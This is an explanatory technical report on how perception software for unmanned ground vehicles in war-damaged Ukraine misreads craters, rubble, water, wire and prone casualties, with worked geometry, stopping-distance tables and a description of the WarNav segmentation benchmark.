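# Perception safety for unmanned ground vehicles in conflict-affected terrain, and how well models trained on civilian driving data transfer to it

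## Ground robots, damaged terrain and what their perception has to do

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a ground vehicle with no one aboard. A person drives it over a radio or satellite link, its own software drives it, or control switches between the two. Armies use UGVs to carry supplies, fetch the wounded, lay and clear mines, and attack. In Ukraine they have gone from experimental to routine equipment in about two years.

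Perception is the part of the vehicle's software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where there is road and where there is a hole. Perception safety is the study of errors in that description and their effects on the vehicle, its load and the people nearby. Ground broken by shelling makes the problem harder because the models that produce the description learn from labelled images. Coupvent des Graviers, Ammar and colleagues (2025), in *WarNav*, a test set of photographs from war-damaged Ukraine, note that most such images for ground vehicles come from orderly, undamaged cities.

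### Ground robots in Ukraine in 2026

Ukrainian units completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions with UGVs in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. Loads usually weigh 200 to 300 kg, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). One model, the Varkhan, carries up to 300 kg for 37 km and reaches 20 km/h, according to its maker's figures in Mint (2026).

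The ministry's published mission counts include only successes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's situational awareness software, and earn points they can spend on equipment, which gives them a reason to report successes.

The number of vehicles is less certain than the number of missions. In May, Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reported that 25,000 UGVs were contracted in the first half of the year and that President Zelenskyy had announced a plan for 50,000 in the whole of 2026. In August the ministry put the contracts since January at "more than 22,000", almost twice the 2025 total, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). The later, lower figure is safer to use. Russia also runs UGVs, and Ukraine's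 ministry claims that drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and late November, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026).

Ground robots mostly carry supplies, but they also have combat, engineering and medical roles. Ryan (2026), writing about a Ukrainian counteroffensive around the town of Lyman, lists minefield clearance, obstacle breaching, exploding UGVs and UGVs with grenade launchers. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports a robot attack that Russian drones defeated. Medical evacuation by robot gets a lot of press coverage relative to how often it happens. In UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), soldiers of the Lava regiment, a Ukrainian unmanned systems unit, estimated that ground robots carry out up to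 0.3% of all medical evacuations.

People still do most of the driving. Oleksandr Yabchanka, a captain in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (July 2025) that every UGV needs a crew. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, found that most UGVs were under manual or semi-autonomous control. The evidence for that finding is thin, since it rests on one interview with a developer, but Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes much the same thing at a leading unit that reporters visited in September 2026. The operators there sit in a command centre with controllers in hand, watching a black-and-white video feed.

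This arrangement depends on a communication link, and Kostiuk and colleagues call the reliability of that link the central constraint on UGV operations, since both armies jam radio signals heavily. None of the remedies they list is complete. Mesh networks, in which each radio passes the signal to the next, help over uneven ground. Relay drones extend the range, but the enemy spots them easily. Starlink satellite terminals solve the range problem but lose the connection under foliage. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, says that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. That may well be true, but a purely remote-controlled vehicle that loses its link must still either stop in the open or carry on blind.

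Software that can drive the next few hundred metres by itself would remove that choice. The Lava soldiers, who have reported one such autonomous mission, say they want it partly because communications can be lost. They also want operators to be free to watch for mines and drone ambushes instead of steering.

The ground is the other difficulty. An infantryman whom Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed described fast-changing terrain littered with debris and destroyed equipment, any of which can trap a UGV and end its mission. Today a human operator watches for these hazards on a video feed, but once software drives the vehicle, the perception model has to detect them.

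### From one camera frame to the wheels

A hypothetical example shows the steps in the perception task. A UGV is driving along a dirt track at 2 metres per second. A shell crater blocks the track a few metres ahead, but the field to the left is firm enough to drive on. The camera delivers one frame.

An image is a grid of pixels, each a set of colour values. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or building, to every pixel. A neural network computes a score for each class at each pixel, and the pixel gets the class with the highest score. The developers fix the list of classes before training. WarNav scores five classes: road, other drivable ground, pedestrian, vehicle, and background. Craters, rubble and burnt-out cars all go into background, along with buildings and the sky, as places where the vehicle cannot drive.

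**Class map to cost map.** The labels are still attached to positions in the image, but planning a route requires positions on the ground. The software therefore projects the pixels onto a grid seen from above, using the camera's known height and angle together with either measured distances or an assumption that the ground is flat. Each grid cell then gets a cost that represents its traversability, meaning whether a particular vehicle can cross that patch and how difficult the crossing would be. WarNav counts off-road ground as drivable if a military 4x4 could cross it, but a lip of earth that a 4x4 crosses easily could stop a small robot carrying a casualty.

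**Cost map to path.** A search algorithm adds up the costs along possible routes and returns the route with the lowest total. Suppose a cell of track costs 1, a cell of field costs 2, and a cell of background costs infinity. The straight route is 20 cells long and would cost 20 without the crater. The detour uses 12 cells of track and 14 of field, so it costs 12 + 28 = 40. When the crater is correctly labelled as background, the straight route costs infinity and the planner returns the detour.

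**Path to wheel command.** A controller converts the path into a forward speed $v$ and a turn rate $\omega$. On a vehicle that steers like a tank, with its left and right wheels a distance $b$ apart, a left turn then needs (ignoring slip)

$$v_{\text{left}} = v - \frac{\omega b}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{right}} = v + \frac{\omega b}{2}$$

At 2 m/s, with the left and right wheels 1 m apart and a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the left wheels run at 1.75 m/s and the right wheels at 2.25 m/s, so the vehicle turns left around the crater. The whole chain runs again when the next frame arrives.

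In this simplified chain, nothing after the first step checks the labels. Real vehicles can add lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues treat segmentation as one of several onboard sources of information. But if no other sensor contradicts a wrong label, the vehicle drives as if the label were correct.

### How the two errors end

If a worse model labels the crater in the same frame as road, the crater's cells cost 1 each. The straight route then costs 20 against 40 for the detour, and the planner sends the vehicle into the crater. This is a false-drivable error, in which the model labels ground as drivable when the vehicle cannot safely cross it. If the model instead labels the crater correctly but mistakes the rough field for background, it makes a false-blocked error. Both routes then cost infinity, and the vehicle stops in front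 of a field it could have crossed.

A false-drivable error can strand a robot in the middle of a casualty evacuation. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* describes how Gimli, a robot used by Ukraine's 58th Brigade, got stuck in mud in the middle of an open field while carrying a wounded man. The crew sent a second, smaller robot, Ardal, which dragged Gimli free. The man was evacuated, but the operation took more than six hours. A human operator and a navigator ran the mission, so it is not evidence about any perception model. The physical outcome would be the same, however, if a model had misjudged the ground.

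A second robot is not always available to recover the first. Kostiuk and colleagues report that units typically have two or three robots per 30 soldiers and cannot risk losing one to save another. Soldiers sometimes go instead, which defeats much of the purpose of using a robot. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes soldiers entering dangerous ground near Pokrovsk to bring back disabled UGVs. Recovery can also depend on luck. In November 2026, two locals on bicycles stopped and pulled a stuck combat robot out with a rope, according to Mukhina's *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (2026).

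A false-blocked error is more dangerous near the front than on a civilian road, where a car that stops for no reason often just annoys the people behind it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a zone near the front, 20 to 30 km deep, in which drones detect and target any movement. A vehicle that sits still in the open or takes a long detour gives those drones more time to hit it, and the detour also uses up battery. When an autonomous vehicle can't interpret a scene, the usual remedy is to ask a remote operator for help, but here the software may be driving because the operator's link has been lost.

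Human drivers already face this trade-off. Vilne Radio's *Із Лимана наземним роботом евакуювали двох цивільних* reports that operators evacuating two civilians from Lyman, one of them a wounded man on a stretcher, wanted to hurry because drones could strike the route at any moment, but craters and debris forced them to go carefully. Developers can shift the balance in software, for instance by accepting ground as drivable only when the network's score for it is very high. Vehicles should then drive into fewer craters but stop more often when nothing is in the way. To set that threshold sensibly, developers need some idea of how often the model makes each error on the ground in question.

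### How researchers score a class map

The standard score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it takes the pixels that the model and a human annotator both gave that class, and divides them by the pixels that either of them gave it:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ (true positives) is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ (false positives) is the number wrongly assigned to it, and $FN$ (false negatives) is the number of pixels of that class that the model missed. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

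Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 400 are drivable and 600 are background. Model A labels 420 pixels as drivable, 380 of them correctly. That leaves 40 false positives and 20 misses, so its IoU for drivable ground is 380/440, or 0.86. Model B labels only 340 pixels as drivable, all of them correctly, and misses 60, so its IoU is 340/400, or 0.85. Averaging each model's IoUs for drivable ground and background gives both an mIoU of 0.88.

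But if Model A's 40 false positives are the crater, A sends the vehicle into it and B does not, even though A has the slightly better IoU for drivable ground. IoU counts false positives and false negatives equally in its denominator, so it cannot distinguish a false-drivable error from a false-blocked one. A high IoU is a good sign about a model overall, but it does not measure how often the vehicle will end up in a crater.

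The score also depends on the images used to measure it. A domain gap is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Part of the gap is in appearance, such as mud instead of asphalt or broken walls instead of façades, and part is in the list of classes. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled city street scenes, has 19 classes, none of which is crater or rubble. A standard network trained on it therefore assigns each pixel of a crater one of those 19 labels, possibly "road" or "terrain".

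Zero-shot transfer means using a model across such a gap without training it on any data from the new setting. The term does not imply that the model will perform well there.

### Why images of the place come late

In-situ images are taken in the area where the vehicle will operate. Lacking them for training is a separate problem from lacking them for testing, and the literature on transfer mostly deals with training. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues trained their models without any war-zone images, but they could measure how well zero-shot transfer worked because they had 200 hand-labelled photographs from Ukraine to test on. A unit about to enter a village for the first time has no such photographs, so it can't measure whether its model performs as well there as the models in the paper did, or much worse. Developers can use unlabelled images to adapt a model, but they need labels to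 compute an IoU.

The obvious answer is to go and collect labelled images first. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale, for reasons of safety and operational constraints, and divide what a military user can realistically expect into three stages:

- **Mission preparation.** Rough terrain data exist, but they do not necessarily represent the battlefield as it now is.
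- **After the first mission.** The vehicle has gathered some sparse data along the route it drove, and developers can make a first major adaptation of the model.
- **Repeated missions.** Each run adds data, and developers can adapt the model in small steps.

The first mission therefore relies entirely on what the model learned elsewhere. The data it gathers will be lopsided, since they cover the route the planner considered passable and include little of the ground it avoided. If the vehicle is lost, its images survive only if the link was good enough to send them, and images would be most useful from the places that destroy or trap vehicles. Even the third stage does not last, because artillery keeps changing the ground. A road the vehicle photographed on Monday can have a new crater by Wednesday.

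## Why cameras and lidar misread craters, rubble and wrecks

An ordinary camera doesn't measure distance. Lidar does, but at far fewer points than a camera has pixels, and without colour. *A Survey on Sensor Technologies for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Liu, Yuan and Li, 2020) lists the usual weaknesses of each. Poor light and bad weather degrade camera images. Lidar works by day and night, but rain, fog and sandstorms disturb it, and its points become sparser with distance. It also performs badly on dark or mirror-like surfaces, which absorb the laser pulse or reflect it away from the sensor. Stereo cameras calculate distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions, but they still need light. Lidar can also make an army's vehicles easier to detect because it emits light, whereas a camera only receives it.

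### Craters and trenches

A negative obstacle is a hazard below ground level, such as a crater, ditch or trench. A ground vehicle views it from a very shallow angle.

Take flat ground, a sensor at height $h$, and a hole of width $w$ whose near edge is a distance $R$ away. The line of sight to the near edge points down at an angle of about $h/R$ (in radians, for small angles). The line to the far edge points down at about $h/(R+w)$. Everything the sensor receives from inside the hole arrives between those two lines, so the hole takes up an angle of

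$$\theta_{\text{hole}} \approx \frac{h}{R} - \frac{h}{R+w} = \frac{hw}{R(R+w)}$$

When $R$ is much larger than $w$, this angle is approximately $hw/R^2$, so doubling the distance cuts it to about a quarter. An obstacle of height $H$ takes up an angle of about $H/R$, which only halves when the distance doubles.

From a sensor 1.5 m up, a crater 2 m wide whose near edge is 20 m away takes up a vertical angle of $1.5 \times 2 / (20 \times 22)$, or about 0.007 radians. A block 0.5 m high at the same distance takes up 0.025 radians, nearly four times as much. Lowering the sensor to 0.5 m, as on a small robot, shrinks the crater to 0.0023 radians and leaves the block at 0.025. In a camera whose pixels each cover 0.001 radians, the block is 25 pixels high, while the crater is seven pixels high from the higher sensor and about two from the lower one. Those few rows show earth, often the same colour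 as the track, so a segmentation network can easily make a false-drivable error by labelling them as track.

The visible sliver is the top of the far wall, down to $hw/R$ below ground level. At 20 m, this is 15 cm for the higher sensor and 5 cm for the lower one, so a dip 20 cm deep and a crater 2 m deep look the same if their walls are steep. To see the foot of the far wall in a hole 1 m deep, the higher sensor has to come within 3 m of the edge and the lower one within 1 m. A rim of thrown-up earth hides more of the wall, as lowering the sensor would, although the rim itself may show up as a small bump.

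Lidar can also miss a crater that falls between its beams. If the sensor sits 1.5 m above flat ground and its beams are 2° apart vertically, the beams on either side of one that hits the ground at 20 m will hit at about 13.6 m and 37.5 m. A 2 m crater fits into either gap without a beam touching it. The gaps fill in as the vehicle moves, but by then the vehicle is closer to the crater.

Tests are consistent with the geometry. *ShadowNav* (2023), a study of navigation on the Moon, tested stereo cameras at night on real holes on Earth. The cameras measured distances densely up to the near edge. At 5 m they also captured the far edge, but at 10 m they returned only scattered measurements of it. *Negative Obstacle Detection System*, a web page from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes holes and ditches at range as nearly impossible for lidar to detect and difficult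 for cameras. NREC was promoting its own detector, but the calculation above gives its claim considerable support.

Researchers at Mississippi State University and the US Army's engineering research centre got an even worse result for lidar in *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation* (2021). In 175 simulated runs at 2.5 to 17.5 m/s, a vehicle with a lidar 2 m up drove towards a hole 1 m across and 0.6 m deep. The software never detected the hole, although their formula had predicted detection at close range. They suspect that the formula overestimated detection because it counted fractions of laser points, whereas a real scan contains only whole ones.

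The detector in this simulation needed at least 13 lidar points in the hole to measure how sharply the ground curved. The researchers argue that nearly all detectors have a similar requirement. That seems too strong, because software can also look for a gap where ground points should be, although a gap is weaker evidence of a hole than a measured drop.

Viewing the ground from above removes most of the geometric problem. In the same simulations, lidars on a drone 40 m up detected the hole from 60 to 110 m away, in 89% to 98% of runs depending on the model. The simulations assumed very accurate positioning, which jamming near the front would threaten. Drone maps also contain errors. In the field demonstrations in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), a drone's map marked some buildings as roads. The UGV corrected many such errors, but a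 safety operator had to take over when the errors led it through curbs and other difficult obstacles.

### Detection range and stopping distance

Detecting a hole helps only if the vehicle can still stop. The Mississippi State researchers use the standard formula for stopping distance,

$$R_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + vT + B$$

where $v$ is speed, $\mu$ is friction, $g$ is gravity (9.8 m/s²), $T$ is reaction time and $B$ is a safety margin. Their off-road values are $\mu = 0.65$, $T = 0.25$ s and $B = 2$ m. The table applies the formula at four speeds and then changes one value at a time. The mud friction of 0.2 and the two-second reaction are illustrative.

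| Speed | Firm ground, 0.25 s reaction | Mud, 0.25 s reaction | Firm ground, 2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.8 m | 3.5 m | 6.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 5.2 m | 9.6 m | 14.0 m |
| 8 m/s | 9.0 m | 20.3 m | 23.0 m |
| 12 m/s | 16.3 m | 41.7 m | 37.3 m |

If a detector needs a hole to span at least 0.01 radians, solving the earlier equation for $R$ shows that it can detect the 2 m crater from 16.3 m away with the sensor 1.5 m high, and from 9.0 m away with the sensor 0.5 m high. On firm ground with quick software, the vehicle with the higher sensor could drive at about 12 m/s and the one with the lower sensor at about 8 m/s. Both speeds are well above the Varkhan's claimed maximum of 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), so a wide crater on flat, firm ground should be manageable for a slow UGV.

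At 5 m/s, however, either mud or a two-second delay eliminates this margin by taking the low-sensor vehicle's stopping distance beyond 9.0 m. A narrower hole also eliminates it, because the low sensor detects a trench 0.6 m wide at only 5.2 m, which is exactly the best-case stopping distance at 5 m/s. *LWIR Passive Perception System* (2016), which covers perception for a UGV with a top speed of 5 m/s, gives a version of the stopping-distance formula that includes the incline. With the same friction and reaction time, a 15° descent increases the stopping distance at that speed from 5.2 to 6.7 m.

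Slower is usually safer, but *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vehicle can get stuck in a ditch at moderate speed and jump the same ditch at a higher one. Their system gives each patch of ground a penalty that varies with speed and is highest at the most dangerous speed for that patch. It cut detours by 75%. Jumping a ditch would rarely suit a UGV carrying a wounded person, but the example shows that whether a terrain label is correct can depend on the vehicle's speed.

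### When no laser pulse comes back

A crater can appear on a lidar map as a strip of ground with no points. A boulder can leave a similar strip behind it by blocking the pulses, and so can the gap between two widely spaced beams. The software has to respond to the strip before it can determine the cause.

*Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (Thakker, Alatur and colleagues, 2020) describes software for robots that explored mines, power plants and caves. The software marked an area as impassable when a possible hole was hidden from view and too few ground points surrounded it. This cautious rule guards against classifying unsafe ground as drivable, but it also produced false detections of holes, especially in the sensors' blind spots.

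Hines, Stepanas and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation*, begin by assuming the best case about ground the robot has not observed. Their software divides the space around the robot into 10 cm cubes and marks each as occupied, free or unobserved. A lidar pulse that passes through a cube is evidence that the cube is free. Where a free cube sits directly on top of an unobserved one, and the software finds no real surface in that column, it places a virtual surface. The real ground should be no higher than this, since pulses have crossed the space above, so the virtual surface is the gentlest slope that could be hidden there.

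Beyond the edge of a hole, the virtual surface follows the lowest line of sight over that edge, so its slope is about $h/R$, where $h$ is the sensor's height and $R$ is its distance from the edge. For a sensor 1.5 m above the ground, the slope is 4° at 20 m, 17° at 5 m and 37° at 2 m. From far away, every hole looks like a gentle ramp, so the planner allows the robot to drive towards it. As the robot gets closer, either real ground comes into view or the virtual surface becomes too steep and the planner steers the robot away.

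Hines and colleagues compared virtual surfaces with two simpler rules in simulation, running each rule ten times on a trench and ten times on a downward ramp. When the planner treated hidden ground as impassable, the robot never fell into the trench, but it never got down the ramp either. Treating hidden ground as passable got the robot down the ramp every time but also drove it into the trench every time. With virtual surfaces, the robot succeeded in all 20 runs. The simulated ground was smooth, which made the task easier for all three rules.

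The method's weakness is that the robot has to get close to the edge. If the steepest slope it can manage is 30°, the virtual surface exceeds that limit only when the sensor is within 2.6 m of the edge, or within 0.9 m for a sensor mounted 0.5 m up. Hines and colleagues report a delay of seconds between the robot reaching a position from which it could judge the hole and the result appearing on the map. At 2 m/s, the robot would travel 4 m during a two-second delay. They say the robot should stop and wait for new measurements, and report that in testing it often ended up on slopes it could not cross without sliding towards the drop.

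Virtual surfaces also form in the shadows behind obstacles. The software therefore marks a steep virtual surface as fatal only along its upper edge, where it meets higher ground that the lidar has measured. This marks the lip of a hole as fatal but leaves the shadow behind a boulder open for planning.

Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, ask for more evidence before they call a gap a hole. Their software first rules out gaps hidden behind obstacles, small steps or upward slopes. That still left many false holes, for example when a robot turned from a narrow passage into a new room and the lidar had not yet covered the floor. So they added a coverage check. For each gap, the software keeps the average position $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ from which the robot has had an unobstructed view of it. The gap counts as a hole only once the robot's current position $(x, y)$ is far enough from that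 average:

$$(x - \bar{x})^2 + (y - \bar{y})^2 \ge d^2$$

The check counts a gap as a hole only when the robot is at least $d$ from the average of the positions from which it has viewed the gap. If $d$ is 1 m, a robot that stands still never passes the check, because its position and the average are the same. If it views the gap from 0, 1 and 2 m along its path, the average is 1 m and the robot is 1 m beyond it, so the gap counts as a hole. The check removes false alarms but requires the robot to move, and a UGV on a straight track is mostly moving towards the hole.

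Some doubt always remains, and Dixit and colleagues include it in the cost of each cell. If $m$ is the expected cost and $s$ its standard deviation, the planner uses

$$\text{cost} = m + s\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{1-\alpha}$$

which is the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases, assuming a normal distribution ($\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are its density and cumulative distribution). With $\alpha = 0.9$, a cell with an expected cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 costs about 2.8, while a cell with the same expected cost and no uncertainty still costs 1. Raising $\alpha$ makes the vehicle avoid poorly measured ground, so it makes fewer false-drivable errors and more false-blocked ones.

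### Water-filled holes

Water hides the shape of a crater. Still water looks to a camera like a flat surface reflecting the sky, and muddy water can look like wet road. In either case, the vehicle is likely to classify the crater as drivable.

Lidar pulses often do not return from water, which leaves a gap in the data. Hines and colleagues could not build virtual surfaces over water because their lidar's software did not reliably record which pulses had failed to return. The pulses that do return from mud and water are weak, so Dixit and colleagues' software treats a gap surrounded by weak returns as water and a gap surrounded by normal returns as a dry hole.

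A weak lidar return does not show how deep the water is, and depth determines whether a UGV drives through it or sinks. A surface can have an acceptable shape and still not support the vehicle. Thakker and colleagues reported a few cases in which mud or water immobilised a robot, with wheeled robots getting stuck and legged ones falling.

### Rubble

Rubble returns plenty of laser pulses, but it is hard to tell which of them came from the ground. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting Autoware, open-source driving software written mainly for public roads, to large dump trucks on construction sites. Its standard filter separates ground from obstacles with thresholds for slope and height. Depending on the thresholds, it marked uneven ground as obstacles (a false-blocked error) or rocks as ground (a false-drivable error). In a comparison at an off-road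 site, a newer filter, GSeg3D, separated a mannequin, a vehicle and vegetation from uneven ground, but the paper shows example scans and gives no error rates.

Noise makes small rubble even harder to detect. The wheeled robot in Dixit and colleagues' tests has 10 cm of ground clearance, so its software needs to detect 10 cm steps. Detecting one from 100 m away would require measuring the robot's orientation to within 0.06°, which may not be feasible, so the software tolerates larger steps at longer range. Thakker and colleagues' medium-range map leaves out features too small to distinguish from noise, such as rocks smaller than 30 cm. Much of the rubble that could stop a small robot therefore appears on the map only when the robot is close.

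Even a correct height map can lead to a wrong decision. Otsuki and colleagues note that a truck might cross a rut 30 cm deep but should avoid a rock 30 cm high. Hines and colleagues' planner often drove their robot over obstacles that fit between its tracks but were too tall for its belly to clear, and the robot got stuck on top.

A camera does not measure height, and broken brick under dust can be the same colour as the road beside it. *Visual-Geometry GP-based Navigable Space for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that Mask2Former, a widely used segmentation network, occasionally confused earth, ground and grass in real runs, although segmentation reliably distinguished mud from grass in simulation. Dusty rubble and a dusty road are harder to tell apart than earth, ground and grass.

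### Ground hidden by vegetation

Tall grass reflects laser pulses as if it were solid. In its hardest simulated environment, the software in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) could not distinguish high grass from trees or rocks, so it chose poor routes. The planned fix is a model that classifies high grass as drivable. The software also did not yet handle negative obstacles, such as holes and ditches.

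That would reduce false-blocked errors, but the grass may be hiding a rock or a trench. The method in Tech Briefs' *Ladar System Identifies Obstacles Partly Hidden by Grass* is more cautious. It sorts lidar returns into foliage and everything else, and treats an object as an obstacle unless it is confidently classified as foliage. This can reveal a tree trunk behind stalks, but it helps much less with a shell hole because there is no object to classify.

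A rule that grass is never drivable can leave a vehicle stuck. In experiments in *Visual-Geometry GP-based Navigable Space for Autonomous Navigation*, a planner that used only camera labels failed to leave a grassy corner in all three trials, because everything in view belonged to a class it was barred from entering. A vehicle with that rule would not move at all in the overgrown fields that make up much of the open country near a front line. A planner that used only geometry drove onto grass it was supposed to avoid, because it could not recognise grass.

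### Why an unfamiliar object gets a familiar name

Segmentation networks usually convert their class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's probabilities add up to 1 over the listed classes, so it can't assign any probability to "none of these". Suppose a network has only the classes road, terrain and building, and scores a patch of crater at 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. The probabilities are 60%, 37% and 3%, so the network labels the patch as road.

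Subtracting 7 from all three scores makes the patch a poor match for every class, but the network still gives road a probability of 60%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A high probability means that the patch resembles road more than it resembles the other classes, but the patch may still not resemble road very much.

A catch-all background class, such as the one WarNav uses for craters and wrecks, helps only to the extent that the training images show what belongs in it. A network whose background examples were intact buildings and sky may still label the bare earth of a crater as road. Anomaly detectors, which try to flag unfamiliar inputs, are a separate remedy, but they also make errors.

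Changing the list of classes changes which errors a model makes but does not eliminate them. *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy* (2021) compared several such lists. A model that separated free space from obstacles treated all ground as equally drivable, and a model that looked for roads failed in open areas. A version with three levels of driveability had the lowest error, though it still relied on a fixed list.

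Object detectors draw boxes around particular kinds of object and can return no box at all for an unfamiliar one. The standard lidar detector in Autoware has five classes: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. It has no class for rocks, traffic cones, earth banks or heavy machinery, which Otsuki and colleagues list among the things a construction vehicle needs to detect.

### Wrecked and abandoned vehicles

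An abandoned car in good condition is easy for the model to label correctly because it looks like the cars in the training images. The unmanned vehicle then drives around it, unless its planner was written for traffic and makes it wait for the car to move.

A burnt-out car has lost its paint, glass and tyres, so a model may not recognise it as a car. That may matter little if the model calls it a building, because the vehicle will avoid it just as well. It is more dangerous if the model labels parts of the wreck as terrain, especially flattened panels or a track lying on the road. Lidar should register the bulk of a wreck by its height alone, but soot can absorb much of the pulse, so Liu and colleagues' warning about dark surfaces would apply. Otsuki and colleagues tested their filters on an intact vehicle, so the effect of burning is a deduction from how the sensors work, and estimating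 an error rate would require a test.

### People lying down

At 20 m, a standing person 1.7 m tall spans about 4.9° vertically, while someone lying flat, about 25 cm high, spans about 0.7°. A lidar with beams 2° apart would put two or three rows of points on the standing person and one or none on the person lying down. Even if some points land on a casualty, they may fall below the obstacle height threshold, since software that ignores rocks less than 30 cm high could also ignore a person lying flat.

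The camera has more pixels to work with, but most pedestrians in street images are upright, and a soldier in muddy clothing on muddy ground offers little contrast. A living person is usually warmer than the ground at night, so an infrared camera should help. Otsuki and colleagues' better filter picked out a mannequin, but they do not report results by posture, so this is only weak evidence about the wounded. Missing a wounded person would be a false-drivable error, and evacuation robots are sent to places where people are lying on the ground.

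### Wire, netting and cables

A 3 mm wire seen from 10 m away spans 0.0003 radians, less than a third of a pixel in the example camera above. The pixel mixes the wire's colour with whatever is behind it, and the network labels the mixture as ground. Thakker and colleagues found it hard to detect obstacles about as small as the noise in their distance sensors. They worked with rocks and narrow passages, and wire is thinner than either.

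A laser pulse that clips a wire can produce two echoes, a faint one from the wire and a stronger one from the ground behind. Many lidars can be set to keep the first, strongest or last echo. Otsuki and colleagues recommend keeping the last one in dusty conditions because it preserves the ground behind the dust, but this setting would also discard the wire's echo. Mapping can remove the wire too. The detector in *An Analytic Model for Negative Obstacle Detection with Lidar and Numerical Validation* kept only the lowest points in each grid cell, so a wire at knee height would vanish from the map once a pulse reached the ground beneath it.

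These are false-drivable errors, and they can leave wire wound around an axle. Netting can also cause the opposite error, because a dense net may return enough lidar pulses to look like a wall even where the vehicle could push through it.

### Ordnance on the surface

Resolution is less of a problem with surface ordnance. A munition 10 cm high at 10 m covers about ten pixels in the same camera. But geometric software classifies objects by whether the vehicle can clear them, so if a robot has slightly more than 10 cm of clearance, the software would classify the munition as drivable. A camera model with no ordnance class labels those pixels as something else, probably the surrounding ground. The result is a false-drivable error even though every height measurement was correct.

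This follows from the design of the navigation software in these studies, which its developers built for rocks, steps and slopes. Their results do not show how often a purpose-built ordnance detector would succeed. Such a detector would involve a trade-off, because a shelled road is covered in fragments, cans and spent casings, and a vehicle that stopped for all of them would block the road.

### Smoke, dust, mud on the lens and darkness

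Dense dust close to a lidar can return a stronger echo than the ground behind it. Otsuki and colleagues found that when the lidar kept the strongest echo, the dust cloud dominated the scan. Software can mistake such a cloud for an obstacle, which is a false-blocked error. Keeping the last echo instead helped. The team also found that dust returned weak pulses, while cones and a mannequin behind it returned strong ones, so their software deletes weak points that are not part of the ground.

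Such a filter might also delete real obstacles. A soot-black wreck could return pulses about as weak as those from dust, so a filter meant to prevent false-blocked errors from dust would cause a false-drivable error at the wreck. The threshold must also be set separately for each lidar, because different models report pulse strength on different scales.

Smoke can hide the scene from an ordinary camera, but a segmentation network still assigns a class to every obscured pixel. *Air-Ground Collaborative Robots for Fire and Rescue Missions* (2024), a survey, reports that smoke and heat degrade sensors and that spreading fire and collapsing structures change the scene quickly. A map made a few minutes earlier may therefore be a poor substitute for the missing view.

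Otsuki and colleagues list mud on the sensor among the problems at construction sites but do not measure its effect. Mud on a camera lens replaces part of the image with a dark blur, which the network labels like any other patch. On a lidar, mud blocks pulses, and if the blocked part faces straight ahead, the missing returns could look like a hole that stays in front of the vehicle however far it drives. This false hole might even pass a coverage check, because no obstacle explains the gap and the robot keeps changing position. Comparing the scan with one from a second sensor would expose the fault. Thakker and colleagues fitted several types of sensor partly so that the robot could still perceive its surroundings after any single failure.

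Ordinary cameras capture little in the dark, and headlights would give away the vehicle's position. Lidar still works. So do infrared cameras, which emit nothing, but Liu and colleagues rate their accuracy as low. Stereo cameras can still work to some extent at night, as the *ShadowNav* trial showed at 5 and 10 m. The trial's software for finding the edges of holes also marked some vegetation as edges. The researchers had not switched on the step that rejects false detections, so a complete system might do better.

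## How the WarNav benchmark was built and what it measures

WarNav consists of 5,554 daytime photographs from the war in Ukraine, 200 of them labelled by hand. Researchers at Safran, a French aerospace and defence company, and CEA List, a French public research institute, published it in November 2025 with money from the European Defence Fund. Developers can use WarNav to test a segmentation model on real war damage without sending anyone into a war zone to take pictures.

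### The archive

WarNav's photographs come from Dattalion, an online archive that Ukrainian women founded three days after the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Dattalion says it aims to inform the world's media, store evidence of war crimes and win support for Ukraine. It collects material from witnesses, journalists, news outlets and social media accounts. Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues describe an archive of about 20,000 images and more than 4,000 videos, though Dattalion now advertises over 40,000 photos on its website.

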